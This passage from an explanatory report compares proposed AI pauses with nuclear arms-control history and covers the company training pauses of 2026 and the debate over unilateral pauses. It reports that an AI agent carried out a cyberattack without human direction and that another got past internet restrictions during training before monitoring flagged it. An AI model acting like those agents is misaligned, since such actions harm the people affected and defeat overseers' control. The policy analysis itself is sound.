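The reasoning fits uranium quite well, because the last steps of enrichment are the quickest. AI progress may also speed up near the end. But engineers can calculate how long a given number of centrifuges will take to finish enrichment, and no such formula exists for AI. Davidson and Gan disagree even about how much ten times more compute would speed up research.

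The proposal would also have to start by undoing some progress in AI. According to the proposal, AI could be only one or two years from fully improving itself, which is already less than the target, so at least some of the strongest models of 2026 would be deleted. This would be harder to verify than Iran's shipment of uranium to Russia, because inspectors could weigh the uranium but could hardly prove that a company had deleted its last copy of a file.

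### Matching the measures to past failures

| Measure | Historical failure it answers | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research ban (Scher and colleagues) | Designers prepared weapons while a limit was in force | Ideas are easy to hide |
| Monitoring of large data centers (Scher and colleagues, Plan A) | Nobody watched the Soviet Union prepare to test | A country can expel the inspectors |
| Worldwide coverage (Scher and colleagues) | France tested during the moratorium, and Germany was outside the naval treaties | More governments have to agree |
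| Agreed restart date (Plan A) | Khrushchev ended the moratorium when he chose | Everyone can prepare to race on that date |
| Letting others catch up (Plan A) | Japan resented its lower ratio | More countries are ready to race |
| Minimum breakout time (Iran model) | North Korea turned stored fuel into bomb material in half a year | Nobody can measure it well for AI |

These measures would buy time to respond to a breakout, but none would have settled the Berlin crisis. The Iran deal kept breakout time at about a year while the parties observed it, but then the United States left. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) draw on their nuclear experience to warn AI researchers that although better technology would have helped nuclear inspection, the main obstacles were political, at home and abroad.

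### The company pauses of 2026

Two AI companies halted some of their own work in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some training after an AI agent carried out a cyberattack without human direction, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

OpenAI's next halt went further. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which staff received three minutes later. ChatGPT kept running. OpenAI said it would begin a new training run instead of restarting the one that had gone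 wrong.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anthropic will wait longer if necessary. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model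 that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland expects it to have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model is that it will put them off by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei is measuring a company's position in the race, while Lifland is measuring progress toward dangerous capabilities. A company can lose six weeks to its rivals while its researchers go on improving methods that make the delayed model better.

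Taken literally, Lifland's figure means that Anthropic would recover about 94 percent of the six weeks. That would be close to full catch-up, but the forecast covers a halt to only one kind of work. He expects the waiting period to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

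The pauses show that a large AI company can stop frontier training without shutting down its products, and can restart within days. OpenAI restarted after changing its safeguards, and Anthropic has made any further delay depend on alignment and security. Neither company was waiting for a rival. This is some evidence that a pause can end for technical reasons, at least when it is short and the company sets the terms.

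The two companies' pauses can't show whether a long pause would end in a burst. In Gan's model, research capacity doubles in a year, so 11 days of growth adds about 2 percent, far too little for anyone to notice afterward. Other companies kept working, which removed most of the risk that everybody would restart at once. Nobody had to detect cheating, because neither company had made an agreement with a competitor.

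### Whether one company should stop alone

In the autumn of 2026 the writer Scott Alexander criticized a growing movement that he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness." Its supporters want worried companies, employees and countries to stop building advanced AI immediately, whatever others do. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes and answers his argument.

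Alexander wants a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he would rather have the most safety-minded companies in front, because they could use their lead to work on alignment just before less careful rivals caught up. A company that stops alone gives up that lead. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander said his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

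Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. He argues that safety takes time and money that only companies with a lead can spare, and that a pause would let trailing companies catch up, leaving everyone taking more risks. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, disagrees in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Alexander's fallback would in practice be the same race that openly nationalistic technologists want, only described more kindly.

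The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops research on more capable AI, defines the pause in its own terms and invites others to join. It moves its staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If nobody else pauses, it starts training again. Such a pause risks only part of the company's lead, so most of Alexander's objection doesn't apply.

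How much of a lead a pause puts at risk depends on how long the pause lasts and how rivals make progress. Abu Baker thinks American companies could slow down for a month without losing their lead over China, if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so together. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Scher and colleagues expect China to need only about six months. Under either estimate, the leader could pause for several weeks and stay ahead. A company that paused alone would have much less time before its American rivals caught up, because they may be only a few weeks or months behind.

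Gorbachev's test halt of 1985 closely resembled Irving's plan, since he stopped alone and resumed when the United States didn't join him. The halt did the Soviet Union no obvious harm, but the country already had a large, tested arsenal to rely on. Kim Jong Un's one-sided missile halt ended in a burst of testing. Neither leader persuaded the other side to stop during his halt.

Irving sees a difficulty in his own proposal. A company that promises to pause only if others do must judge whether the others have paused, and he thinks companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence. Governments have had trouble with ambiguous evidence too, as American officials did in 1960 when they suspected the Soviet Union of testing in secret.
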